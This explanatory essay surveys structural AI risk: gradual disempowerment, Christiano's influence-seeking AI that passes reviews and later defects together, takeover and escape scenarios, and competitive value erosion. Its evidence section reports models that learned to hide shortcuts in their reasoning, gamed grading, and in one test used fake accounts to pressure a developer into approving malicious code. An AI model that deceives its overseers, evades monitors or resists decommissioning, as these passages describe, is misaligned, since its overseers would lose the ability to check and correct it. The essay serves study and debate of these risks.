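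Pressure in one area spreads to the others. Suppose a group of highly automated firms becomes very profitable and spends some of the money on lobbying and media. Voters hear, often from chatbots, that human review of important decisions is wasteful and old-fashioned. Parliament repeals the law that required it, and the firms dismiss their reviewers. The government now collects less tax from wages and more from the firms' profits, so it has more reason to listen to the firms. People who want to tax the firms and share out the proceeds need a government that still responds to them and enough fellow citizens who think human influence is worth the cost.

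Feedback like this could also keep a good situation stable, because prosperous citizens can defend their political rights and a responsive government can defend their prosperity. To explain why things would get worse instead, Kulveit and colleagues need something that weakens people in all three areas at once. They argue that AI replaces human work and thought in all of them, so people lose some of their influence in each area just when they need it to protect their influence in the others.

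They conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. In the example above, every AI system may have done exactly what its owner asked. Duvenaud still thinks well-aligned AI advisers are the biggest reason for hope, since they could warn people and help them coordinate. But people can see a disaster coming and fail to stop it, as they did before the First World War. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI that was fully loyal to them, because it might help them organise very effective protests. Ordinary people might get a restricted version while the state kept the full one.

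### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People can lose most of their influence and still get richer. In *relative disempowerment*, they control a shrinking share of the world's resources but may be better off than before. In *absolute disempowerment*, they have less than they used to and may eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people's own spending accounts for 70% of that. Then AI makes the economy ten times as large.

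| | Output | People's share of spending | What people consume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| Relative disempowerment | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Absolute disempowerment | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |

In the second row, people consume over 40% more than they did before, but a business that ignored them would lose only 10% of its possible sales, down from 70%. In the third row, they are also poorer than before. They become poorer once their share falls below 7%, because 7% of 1,000 is 70, the amount they consumed originally. More generally, people as a whole stay at least as well off as long as their share does not shrink by a larger factor than output grows.

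The early stages could be pleasant, because living standards rise as long as the economy grows faster than people's share of it shrinks. During that time, anyone who warns of disaster seems to contradict the evidence. By the time living standards start to fall, people have less than a tenth of the economy's spending power, which leaves them little means to resist.

The totals also don't show how the units are divided among people or how prices change. If the richest 1% of people received 90 of the 100 units in the second row, everyone else would share only 10, and most people would already be far worse off. AI might make entertainment and legal advice almost free but could not create much more land, so people might consume more in total and still struggle to afford somewhere to live.

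### From comfort to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence would be global and permanent, and that it could plausibly end in extinction because human flourishing takes substantial resources. In an interview, Duvenaud explains how this might happen. At first, almost everything gets cheaper and better. People may live in luxury apartments for a long time under little pressure, while the machine economy keeps doubling. Eventually something runs short, perhaps land or energy, and people have to compete with machines for it.

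Duvenaud imagines a family or small community living on an acre of land. The same land and sunlight could support perhaps millions of virtual beings, who might seem more sympathetic or morally superior. The rest of society comes to see the human household as "criminally decadent". A property tax could be enough to force the household out, without soldiers. Duvenaud points out that people already defend such taxes as a way to encourage older people to leave houses that are bigger than they need.

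A guaranteed income might not save people either. If every new person received one, groups that had more children would collect a growing share of the money, and each person would get less. A government could limit who qualifies, but that rule would then determine which kinds of people and other beings multiplied. Duvenaud fears that a badly designed rule could force everyone to have as many children as possible to keep their share.

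His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that humanity needs only a tiny part of the solar system's resources. He expected that the major powers would have to agree on how to divide them before machines spread into space, and that people would get a protected share. Duvenaud asked who could make that promise. Monkeys in a forest beside a growing city may be safe if a single government decides to protect the forest. If the city grows one plot at a time, whoever lives beside the last trees gains by clearing them, even though the city as a whole hardly benefits.

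He therefore thinks the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, which also frightens him, because a mistake at that level could become permanent. He expects machines to make coordination much easier eventually, but people may have lost their influence by then.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he writes that people are unlikely to survive for long once AI systems control the future and a growing share of its resources.

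The weakest step is the claim that people's share of output would fall from small to almost nothing. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep a small rent forever, and a small rent might be plenty. If output rose from 100 to a million, 0.01% of it would still let people consume 100 units a year. For them to die out, that share would have to keep shrinking, or land and other necessities would have to become too expensive.

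It is also unclear how people would lose their share in the first place. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. He does not see why competition would push anyone to let AI own capital, since a person can compete just as well by telling an AI to make as much money as possible and then leaving it alone. Duvenaud and Wiblin doubt that the most productive beings would go without legal rights forever, and once AI systems could own property, their wealth might grow faster than people's. That is plausible over centuries, but it is more of a guess than the earlier claim that firms will replace expensive workers.

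Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence this way. He finds it much harder to see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would lose theirs, since there are perhaps a few dozen of them and they will have honest AI advisers to warn them if alignment is solved. He thinks the argument mostly points to a few people holding nearly all the power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

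He tries to improve the argument by assuming AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. His scenario has about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. People come to think it is fine for AI to spend some resources on projects of its own, even worthless ones. AI that flatters its users and plays down distant dangers sells better than AI that tells the truth. Those who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so they own less of the economy each year. This explains how owners could lose their wealth without anyone stealing it. But the argument then depends on assuming that the AI does not really serve its users' interests, an assumption Kulveit and colleagues wanted to avoid.

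People would also have to be unable to recover what they had lost, as Sienicki and Sienicki require before they call disempowerment permanent. A fall in people's share of spending from 70% to 5% is not enough to show that the loss is permanent, because people with 5% might still control the courts and the army, and could vote themselves a larger share. The process also depends on continued progress in AI, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises from a sociological point of view.

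But the paper's central worry does not depend on extinction, and would still apply if people lived comfortably forever on an allowance they could not change. The paper only has to show that everyone could lose influence permanently, which is still difficult but does not require anyone to take the last acre of land.

### What Kulveit and colleagues propose

Their first proposal is for researchers to track how much influence people and AI systems have over the economy, culture and politics, and to agree on warning signs in advance. In the example above, researchers would watch people's share of spending as well as their standard of living, because the standard of living could keep rising until quite late.

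Governments could limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of some decisions and by taxing AI revenue progressively. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest cultural norms that support human agency. To strengthen human control, they recommend stronger democratic procedures, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent people's interests while remaining competitive. For the longer term, they propose research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to preserve human values in a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems.

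Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Several of their proposals rely on institutions that they expect will weaken. A government that depends on AI companies for most of its revenue will find it hard to raise their taxes, and a firm that must wait for human approval will lose business to foreign rivals that don't have to. These measures would probably work best if countries adopted them together, before most people felt any harm. AI delegates look more promising because they might keep people represented without slowing anything down, but governments would have to let citizens have delegates that were loyal to the citizens themselves.

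Davidson thinks some of this is misguided. He writes that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to an AI system could be a grave mistake once there is strong evidence that it is deeply aligned. He would also leave much of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and they will have better AI to help them. Waiting is reasonable as long as the people who come to understand the problem still have enough power to address it. Mowshowitz knows of no good solution and says that all the known options seem horrible.

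## The view that AI systems gain influence and then fail together

In Paul Christiano's second story, the "bang", AI systems try to gain influence, whereas in gradual disempowerment people can lose influence even though no AI system is trying to gain it. For years, the systems in Christiano's story gain influence by being useful. Then, once society depends on them too heavily to recover from a large failure, many of them stop cooperating at about the same time.

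### How training could produce influence-seeking

*What failure looks like* begins this story with the point that selection tends to favour patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence. Christiano's examples include living organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Bureaucrats who collect favours end up running more of a ministry than colleagues who don't, and their habits come to shape what it does unless rivals or auditors stop them.

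Training an AI system is a search through a huge number of *policies*, or ways of acting on what the system observes, that keeps and refines those that score well. Suppose the search finds a policy that aims at influence and understands its situation. It scores well, because a bad score would lead training to alter or discard it, while a good score leads to deployment and more important work. Developers then can't use the scores to distinguish it from a policy that simply does what they wanted.

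Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Such systems might be common, because many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while its developers intended one narrow goal. But training changes policies in small steps, and a system might learn to do roughly the right thing while it is still too simple to profit from scheming. He finds this only partly reassuring. If a system becomes sophisticated before it has fully grasped the intended goal, seeking influence a little more would raise its score just as much as understanding that goal slightly better. He thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

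One commenter compared the argument with the case of an AI system that collected power-ups in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. If good performance were the best route to influence, the commenter argued, the system should have finished the race to fool its developers into leaving the simulation on. The commenter doubted that a far more detailed model of the world, including the developers, would have changed its behaviour. The case is weak evidence against Christiano's argument, which only concerns policies that understand the world well. But it shows that a system can pursue a score very effectively without any goal beyond the game.

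### Why checks might stop working

Christiano argues that if people take the obvious precaution of giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Careless testing could even make matters worse by favoring influence-seeking systems, which focus on passing the test, over honest systems that focus on their jobs.

Suppose a company has 900 honest AI systems and 100 influence-seeking ones, and retires any that fail a regular review. Honest systems pass 90% of the time, since they sometimes report bad news or make an awkward mistake. Influence-seeking systems pass 99% of the time. After ten reviews, about 314 honest systems and 90 influence-seeking ones remain, so the influence-seeking share has risen from 10% to 22%. After thirty reviews it is about 66%. A review that caught influence-seeking systems more often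 than it failed honest ones would reduce that share instead.

Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems". These attempts work only while the reviewers understand more than the AI systems they review. Once those systems can outthink their reviewers, they can avoid detection and perhaps corrupt the review itself. People would then need AI to do the checking, but training would select the checkers in the same way as the systems they check. An influence-seeking checker could score well by catching minor offenders and ignoring those useful to it.

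Engineers who repeatedly adjust an automated company and keep whatever works are also searching among policies, even though this search isn't confined to one computer. Christiano thinks it may help to avoid training a whole system end to end on its results, because people would understand the system's reasoning better. But once influence-seeking exists, a complicated economy gives it more opportunities to grow.

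### When cooperation stops paying

At first, influence-seeking systems earn money for their owners, give sensible advice so that officials consult them more often, and try to keep people happy. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company takes the money and disappears, or a police system seizes resources to avoid being decommissioned after someone discovers its misconduct. People understand the general danger but can't tell how large it is, and reducing it is expensive, so they may wait for a clear warning. If engineers are good at catching small failures early, there may never be a medium-sized failure to provide that warning.

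Meanwhile society grows more dependent on these systems, until it could not recover from a correlated automation failure. The systems can keep the same goals throughout, because it is their incentives that change. Suppose a system controls 2% of an economy and would control 10% after a permanent breakdown. If people recovered, they would shut it down and it would have nothing. When people have a 95% chance of recovering, joining a breakdown gives the system an average of 0.5%, much less than it already has. Once their chance falls below 80%, the average is more than 2%. In general, a system that cares only about its average share gains by joining when

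(1 − *r*) × *S* > *s*

where *r* is the chance that people recover, *S* is the system's share after a permanent breakdown and *s* is its present share.

Richard Ngo's objection that the most influential systems have the most to lose also matters in this simple model. A system that already controlled 8% would gain nothing from a breakdown until the chance of recovery fell below 20%. Wei Dai suggested that even a system like this might prefer a catastrophe, because it might expect people to organise eventually and take back what they had lost. During the chaos it could seize resources that people still owned, or people might give it more power in the hope that it would deal with the emergency. Dai added that if the systems expected to gain control of most of the universe anyway, they might leave people alone for now, which he considered almost as bad in the long run.

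Ngo thought that if alignment remained unsolved, AI systems would probably become able to coordinate such a catastrophe eventually. He was quite unsure, because this depends on details such as whether attack is easier than defence, how many powerful systems are mostly aligned, and whether influence-seeking systems are willing to take risks. A cautious system might keep its 2% even if a breakdown would give it more on average.

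### From a local shock to a breakdown

Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster, a serious cyberattack or some other period of weakness. Recovery would first become impossible at such a time, and the emergency would also cause the initial shock.

For example, a cyberattack might close a large port for a week. The software that routes lorries was not trained on such data and sends them to the wrong warehouses. Supermarkets' purchasing systems interpret the missing deliveries as a surge in demand and order five times what they need. A bank's software flags the unusual orders and cuts off credit to the distributors. These systems fail because conditions no longer resemble the ones they were trained on, not because they are seeking influence, and each failure makes conditions more unfamiliar for the next system. Then the influence-seeking system that runs a freight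 company stops obeying the owners and starts using the company's fuel to bargain. Frightened people stop turning up for work, partly because nobody can be sure of getting paid.

Ordinary brittleness could cause much of the damage. Christiano thinks the early consequences might be hard to distinguish from an accident in any complex system, or from a war, especially since many people would probably sympathise with the AI systems. The main difference is that powerful influence-seeking systems would still be running afterwards. He finds it hard to see how unaided humans could withstand such a failure without first making a large, possibly very expensive effort to depend less on brittle machines.

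### Orders that have no effect

People could also lose control to influence-seeking AI systems without any visible catastrophe. As armies, police forces and government offices become automated, leaders' authority comes to depend on a complicated system. If a general gives an order and nothing happens, the government may panic and respond forcefully, but its response consists of more orders, which may also have no effect. AI systems could also gain this control through manipulation or entirely legal means.

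In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Christiano compared people in this situation to someone who is very rich on paper but whose instructions never lead to anything, and who can't find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible. He imagined 10 billion people living alongside 100 billion AI systems of human ability, as if everyone had ten bad employees. Taking work back from the AI systems would be difficult because nothing else could do it as efficiently. The systems might also have seized the machinery that people would need to replace them. Christiano expected that people would mostly not push back, and the world would drift off course as they understood it less and less. If people did try to switch the machines off, the result could be violent.

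In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that in his median outcome people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He told Filan that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

### Catastrophe without world domination

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala argues that an AI system could do enormous harm without being able to dominate the world. He also responds to critics who say that takeover stories depend on many specific details. He calls the risks "disjunctive" because any one of several routes could lead to disaster. If five independent routes each had a 5% chance of causing disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23%. The real total would probably be lower because the routes are not independent, since a single safety measure might block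 several of them.

Sotala's own summary, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), introduces the term *major strategic advantage* for enough power to threaten human society with a catastrophe, such as one that kills at least ten million people. An AI system might gain this advantage through skill at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people, even if it were poor at everything else. How much skill it needs depends on the world's defences. Superhuman intelligence is not essential, because whoever controls a large nuclear arsenal could already start a third world war.

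A system with only a major advantage might also turn against people earlier than in Nick Bostrom's account of the treacherous turn. If two AI systems could each win by preparing for long enough, each risks losing to the other while it waits, so either may attack even when its chances are slim. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many fairly weak prototypes reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. The first disaster might not be existential, but it could leave institutions less able to plan and coordinate, so that the next out-of-control system does more harm.

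An AI system could become powerful without escaping. Its owners might release it to make money, to keep up with competitors, because they are confident that it is safe, or because they think they have an ethical duty to free it. Criminals, terrorists or a desperate, dying person might also release one. A system could also effectively make the decisions while officially confined. Sotala imagines one that only advises a company, but whose advice has never been wrong, so no manager wants to risk their job by rejecting it. In one version, the company is Google, and the adviser writes obscure code that quietly sabotages other people's AI projects until Google dominates the world.

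His "gradual takeover" begins much like gradual disempowerment. People know that letting AI systems run things is risky, but a great deal already depends on the systems, which are profitable and very good at giving people nice things. This makes it easier to believe Christiano's assumption that AI systems would hold real power before anyone could be sure they were trustworthy, but it does less to explain why so many of them would turn against people at once.

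### Collapse without influence-seeking

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a collapse in which no AI system needs to seek influence. She contrasts *decisive* risk, where one abrupt event destroys humanity's prospects, with *accumulative* risk, where smaller harms weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but emissions together can cause irreversible damage.

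She divides the process into four stages. It begins with a disturbance, such as a software bug or corrupted data, which then spreads to systems that depend on the first one. The effects grow, either because one system builds on another's errors or because the disturbance returns to where it started and gets larger each time. Finally, the whole network passes a threshold and changes abruptly. Similar loops can occur in politics, as when a government increases surveillance, its citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken.

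Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Personalised propaganda and convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to handle. For example, people who no longer trust official information may ignore instructions during a power cut.

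*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that the feedback in this scenario only makes things worse. People in it don't organise, rebel or change their minds about AI in ways that slow the damage, though societies have often done so with earlier technologies. Kasirzadeh does allow for partial recoveries, so the disagreement is about why they would keep falling short. Public reactions could also speed up a collapse, as when customers bring down a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail.

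It is also less clear why the collapse in her account would be permanent. In Christiano's account, powerful AI systems would remain and resist people's attempts to regain control. Without such systems, survivors might rebuild, as people have after terrible disasters, unless the damage made that impossible. But her account requires much less of AI. The collapse could happen with systems that have no long-term goals, and solving alignment would not remove the danger from criminals or governments that used obedient AI to do harm.

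### Evidence of influence-seeking in current models

Good behaviour is poor evidence on this question, because Christiano expects honest and influence-seeking systems to behave alike until the influence-seeking ones turn against people. But researchers can study abilities and habits that an influence-seeking system would need. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight such properties, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate without human help. Three reviewers rated each study on whether it measured what it was meant to, covered the whole property and would apply outside the laboratory.

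Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support. The two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. No study scored highly on whether its results would apply in the real world. For the most dangerous abilities, perhaps no study responsibly could, because a fully realistic test of whether a model would spread across the internet might let it spread.

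The most relevant result for Christiano's argument concerns *situational awareness*, a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. A system can't behave well in training for the sake of later influence unless it has some idea that it is in training. Uuk and colleagues rated this property "weakly implausible", and the best-designed study found evidence against it. But Uuk and colleagues covered only models available up to mid-2025, which newer models have since overtaken. They also assessed each property separately, so they could not tell whether one system would combine them to gain power. They excluded cases in which people hand over control, which rules out most of Sotala's routes.

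An accident at Google provides better evidence of what happens when training rewards the appearance of good behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning, the working it produces before it answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open talk of shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, open talk of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

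This small run did not contribute to any released model. It shows that training can teach a model to stop mentioning bad behaviour without stopping the behaviour, which is an important step in Christiano's argument. It does not show that the model was seeking influence, since taking shortcuts and not mentioning them both raised its score. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, though on rare occasions it tried to game its grading during training. The lack of sabotage is mildly reassuring, unless the model recognised that it was being tested.

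Some models have gone well beyond taking shortcuts. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. The model used deception to pursue a goal, but the testers had set that goal, so the incident is better evidence that it was ruthless in pursuing a task than that it sought lasting power. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was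 due to training or to the models recognising that they were being tested, so it is unclear how reassuring the improvement is.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, so these cases are weak evidence about influence-seeking. Anthropic's search for further incidents is more relevant to Christiano's argument, because it shows that the company already relies on its own AI to check its AI, as Christiano expected companies would have to. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, which were more than people could have read. It found no other case as serious.

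Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong covert abilities and are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

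The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers did not find that any Claude model seeks influence. But if the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do much harm, it will rise as they become more capable unless alignment and monitoring improve too. Anthropic acknowledges that its models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

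## The view that competition destroys most of what people value

Even if alignment and monitoring improve until AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the owners will still have rivals. Some writers fear that this rivalry alone could cause value erosion. Their argument draws on the theory of evolution and is much older than today's AI.

### Bostrom's two futures

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) disputes the belief that evolution tends to improve things. Life on Earth has gone from microbes to people who write poetry, but he thinks this record is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, any observers would be on the remaining planets and would see a history of success. And even if progress was almost inevitable so far, it might not continue.

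He describes two ways it could go wrong, both involving *uploading*, or scanning a brain in enough detail to run the mind as software. In the scenario he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Later it becomes possible to separate the parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together better and earn more. An upload can rent its arithmetic from a specialist firm, then its language, and finally an "executive module" that reads its goals and runs its affairs. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, like people who knit their own cardigans, and are gradually outcompeted. The resulting economy may be richer and cleverer than today's but contain no one who is conscious.

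This depends on whether keeping minds whole is efficient. If a language module works well only with the executive module it developed alongside, something like a human mind could survive. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no good reason to be confident in it.

In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious but enjoyment no longer helps them compete. People like jokes, sport and parenting because those tastes were useful in their ancestors' circumstances. In the future, the best way to multiply might be endless repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal" of some measure of output. An upload that took time off would earn less and could afford fewer copies of itself.

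Bostrom thinks people have leisure today partly because their desires haven't adapted to modern conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly any men do. Children also take years to grow up. For both reasons, the economy has grown faster than the population, and average incomes have risen. Uploads and AI systems could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers might double within days, until each copy earned barely enough to keep running. Settling space would only delay this, because even expansion at the speed of light would add resources at a rate proportional to the square of time, while unchecked copying would increase the population exponentially.

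Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as ways of showing off, as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy. Many such displays exist to attract mates, which software doesn't need in order to reproduce. An upload could also prove its abilities by paying an auditor to inspect them directly, much as lenders already trust a bank statement more than an expensive watch. Some displays, such as destroying wealth in public, wouldn't be worth saving anyway. Bostrom doesn't predict either scenario, but he says there is no strong reason to assume that evolution leads towards them or away from them.

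### The multipolar trap

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, found the same pattern in much of ordinary life. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes competitors who are all trying to get more of one thing and have a chance to do so by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and those who refuse die out or lose their place. Once everyone has taken it, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but they have all lost what they sacrificed. The process repeats when another such chance arises.

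In one of his examples, a few rats live on an island full of food, where they lounge about and make art. Each has a dozen young, and within a few generations there are 10,000 rats, the most the island can feed. After that, some rats in every generation must die early. One sect gives up art and uses the time to look for food, so slightly fewer of its members die. After enough generations, no rat makes art. The rats as a group have gained nothing, because the island still feeds only 10,000. Any that took up art again would be the first to starve. A sect that ate the island's nuts at a sustainable rate would fail in the same way, even if every rat could see that the nuts were running out.

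While the island had food to spare, the artists lost nothing by making art. Alexander thinks people now live in a similar time of plenty. Physical limits also protect them, since exhausted workers produce less. Laws and customs help too, and firms and politicians often win by giving people what they want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia loses workers if it cuts wages too far and customers if it spoils the coffee. But a cheap coffee-picking robot would remove the reason to treat workers well, and a pesticide whose harm customers couldn't detect would remove one reason to keep the coffee safe. Alexander expects technology to keep weakening such protections.

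Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog post written in reply, calls this view too pessimistic and argues that niceness can win if people are, say, 95% selfish rather than 100%. Everyday life partly supports this. Most employers pay more than the legal minimum, and firms that deal with each other every year usually keep their promises because they want to keep doing business. But a 95% selfish rat would still lose to a 100% selfish one once the island was full. Much therefore depends on how much slack there is and how quickly a small advantage adds up.

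### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose some firms stop having people review their decisions and grow 6% a year, while firms that keep human review grow 5%. The firms without review start with 1% of the market. The ratio of their size to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99, and each year it is multiplied by 1.06/1.05. They reach half the market after *t* years, where

(1/99) × (1.06/1.05)^*t* = 1, so *t* = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.06/1.05) ≈ 485 years.

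If they grow 10% a year instead, they need about 99 years. Their share rises slowly at first. At 6% growth, it is still only 1.6% after fifty years, and someone watching the market might reasonably conclude that nothing was happening.

This calculation assumes that the advantage never changes, that no firm copies another and that no government intervenes. A constant advantage is a lot to assume over 485 years. If customers lost patience with unreviewed mistakes after fifty years and the extra growth stopped, the share would stay at 1.6%. But AI could shorten the 485 years to about 40 if automated firms did a year's business in a month.

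Imitation matters much more than selection. If 5% of the remaining business also dropped human review each year, half the market would be without it after about 13 years, even with the same small difference in growth. Bostrom notes that competitors who expect to lose might give up what they value before anyone overtakes them. Fear of falling behind could then spread a change within a decade that would take centuries through selection alone. But firms can also copy competitors that bring human review back, which gives people a chance to reverse a change they regret.

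A tax that removed the extra percentage point of growth would hold the share at 1%. Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing to banning it, because a tax would still let people outsource where it helps most. But a country with such a tax would grow more slowly than a country without one, so countries without the tax would gain share in the same way. He concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution in the long run.

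The firms that keep human review still grow. After 99 years at 5% a year, they are about 125 times their original size. Bostrom considers a similar case, in which conscious, pleasure-loving beings survive indefinitely but hold an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. He thinks even this would be a disaster, because their rivals would use up matter and energy, much of it in space, that could have supported worthwhile lives. Whether beings with good values would necessarily lose a race for space is disputed.

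He also gives reasons why these beings couldn't simply spend their own money on protecting their way of life. Stronger rivals might rob them, either openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Their descendants might stop caring about the same things. And if a million people each want worthwhile lives to exist in the far future, each can see that their own contribution makes almost no difference, so they may all spend the money on something else.

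### The Production Web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch turned this kind of competition into a story about AI companies. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes several ways humanity could die out without any one person or AI system being the cause.

The main story begins with software that helps managers. It reads a company's accounts and messages, recommends more profitable decisions, and proves able to manage the staff directly and settle some of their quarrels. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so almost every industry adopts it, and some companies replace their chief executives. The most automated companies respond fastest, and those in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. Factories whose robots can build almost anything join them, forming a "production web" that needs nothing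 from companies outside it. One company in the web develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who receive very generous payoffs.

Human-run banks are now too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the records they relied on. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anyone. Even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. By the time people agree there is a danger, they depend on the factories for basic needs and can't overcome the factories' defences. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

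Critch then changes who does what, but every variant ends with human extinction. In one variant, the software replaces engineers first and managers later. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax theirs too or lose importance. In a much faster variant, automated organisations make deals online. Five exist by day 30, and by day 150 they have agreements with almost every major company. They win people over with free houses, and in the second year they start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

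He calls what these variants share a *robust agent-agnostic process*. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, which makes the process robust. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who walks in front. In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. A bank that refuses to automate loses its customers to one that does, so banking ends up automated whichever bank automates first. War can work the same way. If two countries deter each other by threatening total retaliation, a false alarm from a computer could kill everyone, whether the computer launches the missiles itself or an officer launches them in response.

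Based on this, Critch suggests two interventions. The first is to make sure that every agent involved has a strong enough preference against pushing humanity aside. The second is to reduce the pressure to produce to a tolerable level and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary, though he admits that defining a tolerable level will take more work. Christiano and Critch have disagreed about how far aligning each system with its user would solve the problem.

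The variants show what Critch means by a robust process, but they are weaker evidence that the real economy contains one, since he wrote all the endings. They also involve more than competition, because in each version of the Production Web the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training, which nobody chose. If the software faithfully served its owners, it would be harder to explain why they let the oxygen run out, since they need it too. The best explanation is probably the same as for overfishing. Each owner gets all the profit from one more factory but suffers only a tiny part of the damage, so each might keep building while hoping that everyone else will stop.

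### Natural selection among AI systems

Critch describes companies competing to produce more. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) instead applies evolutionary theory to the AI systems themselves. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in how AI develops, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build safe ones.

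Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" when it spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense. The system need not intend this, just as a cuckoo need not understand why it lays its eggs in other birds' nests. The definition is very broad. Hendrycks counts as selfish many cases in which an AI system takes over someone's job, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, includes systems that help people build AI that is cleverer but harder to understand.

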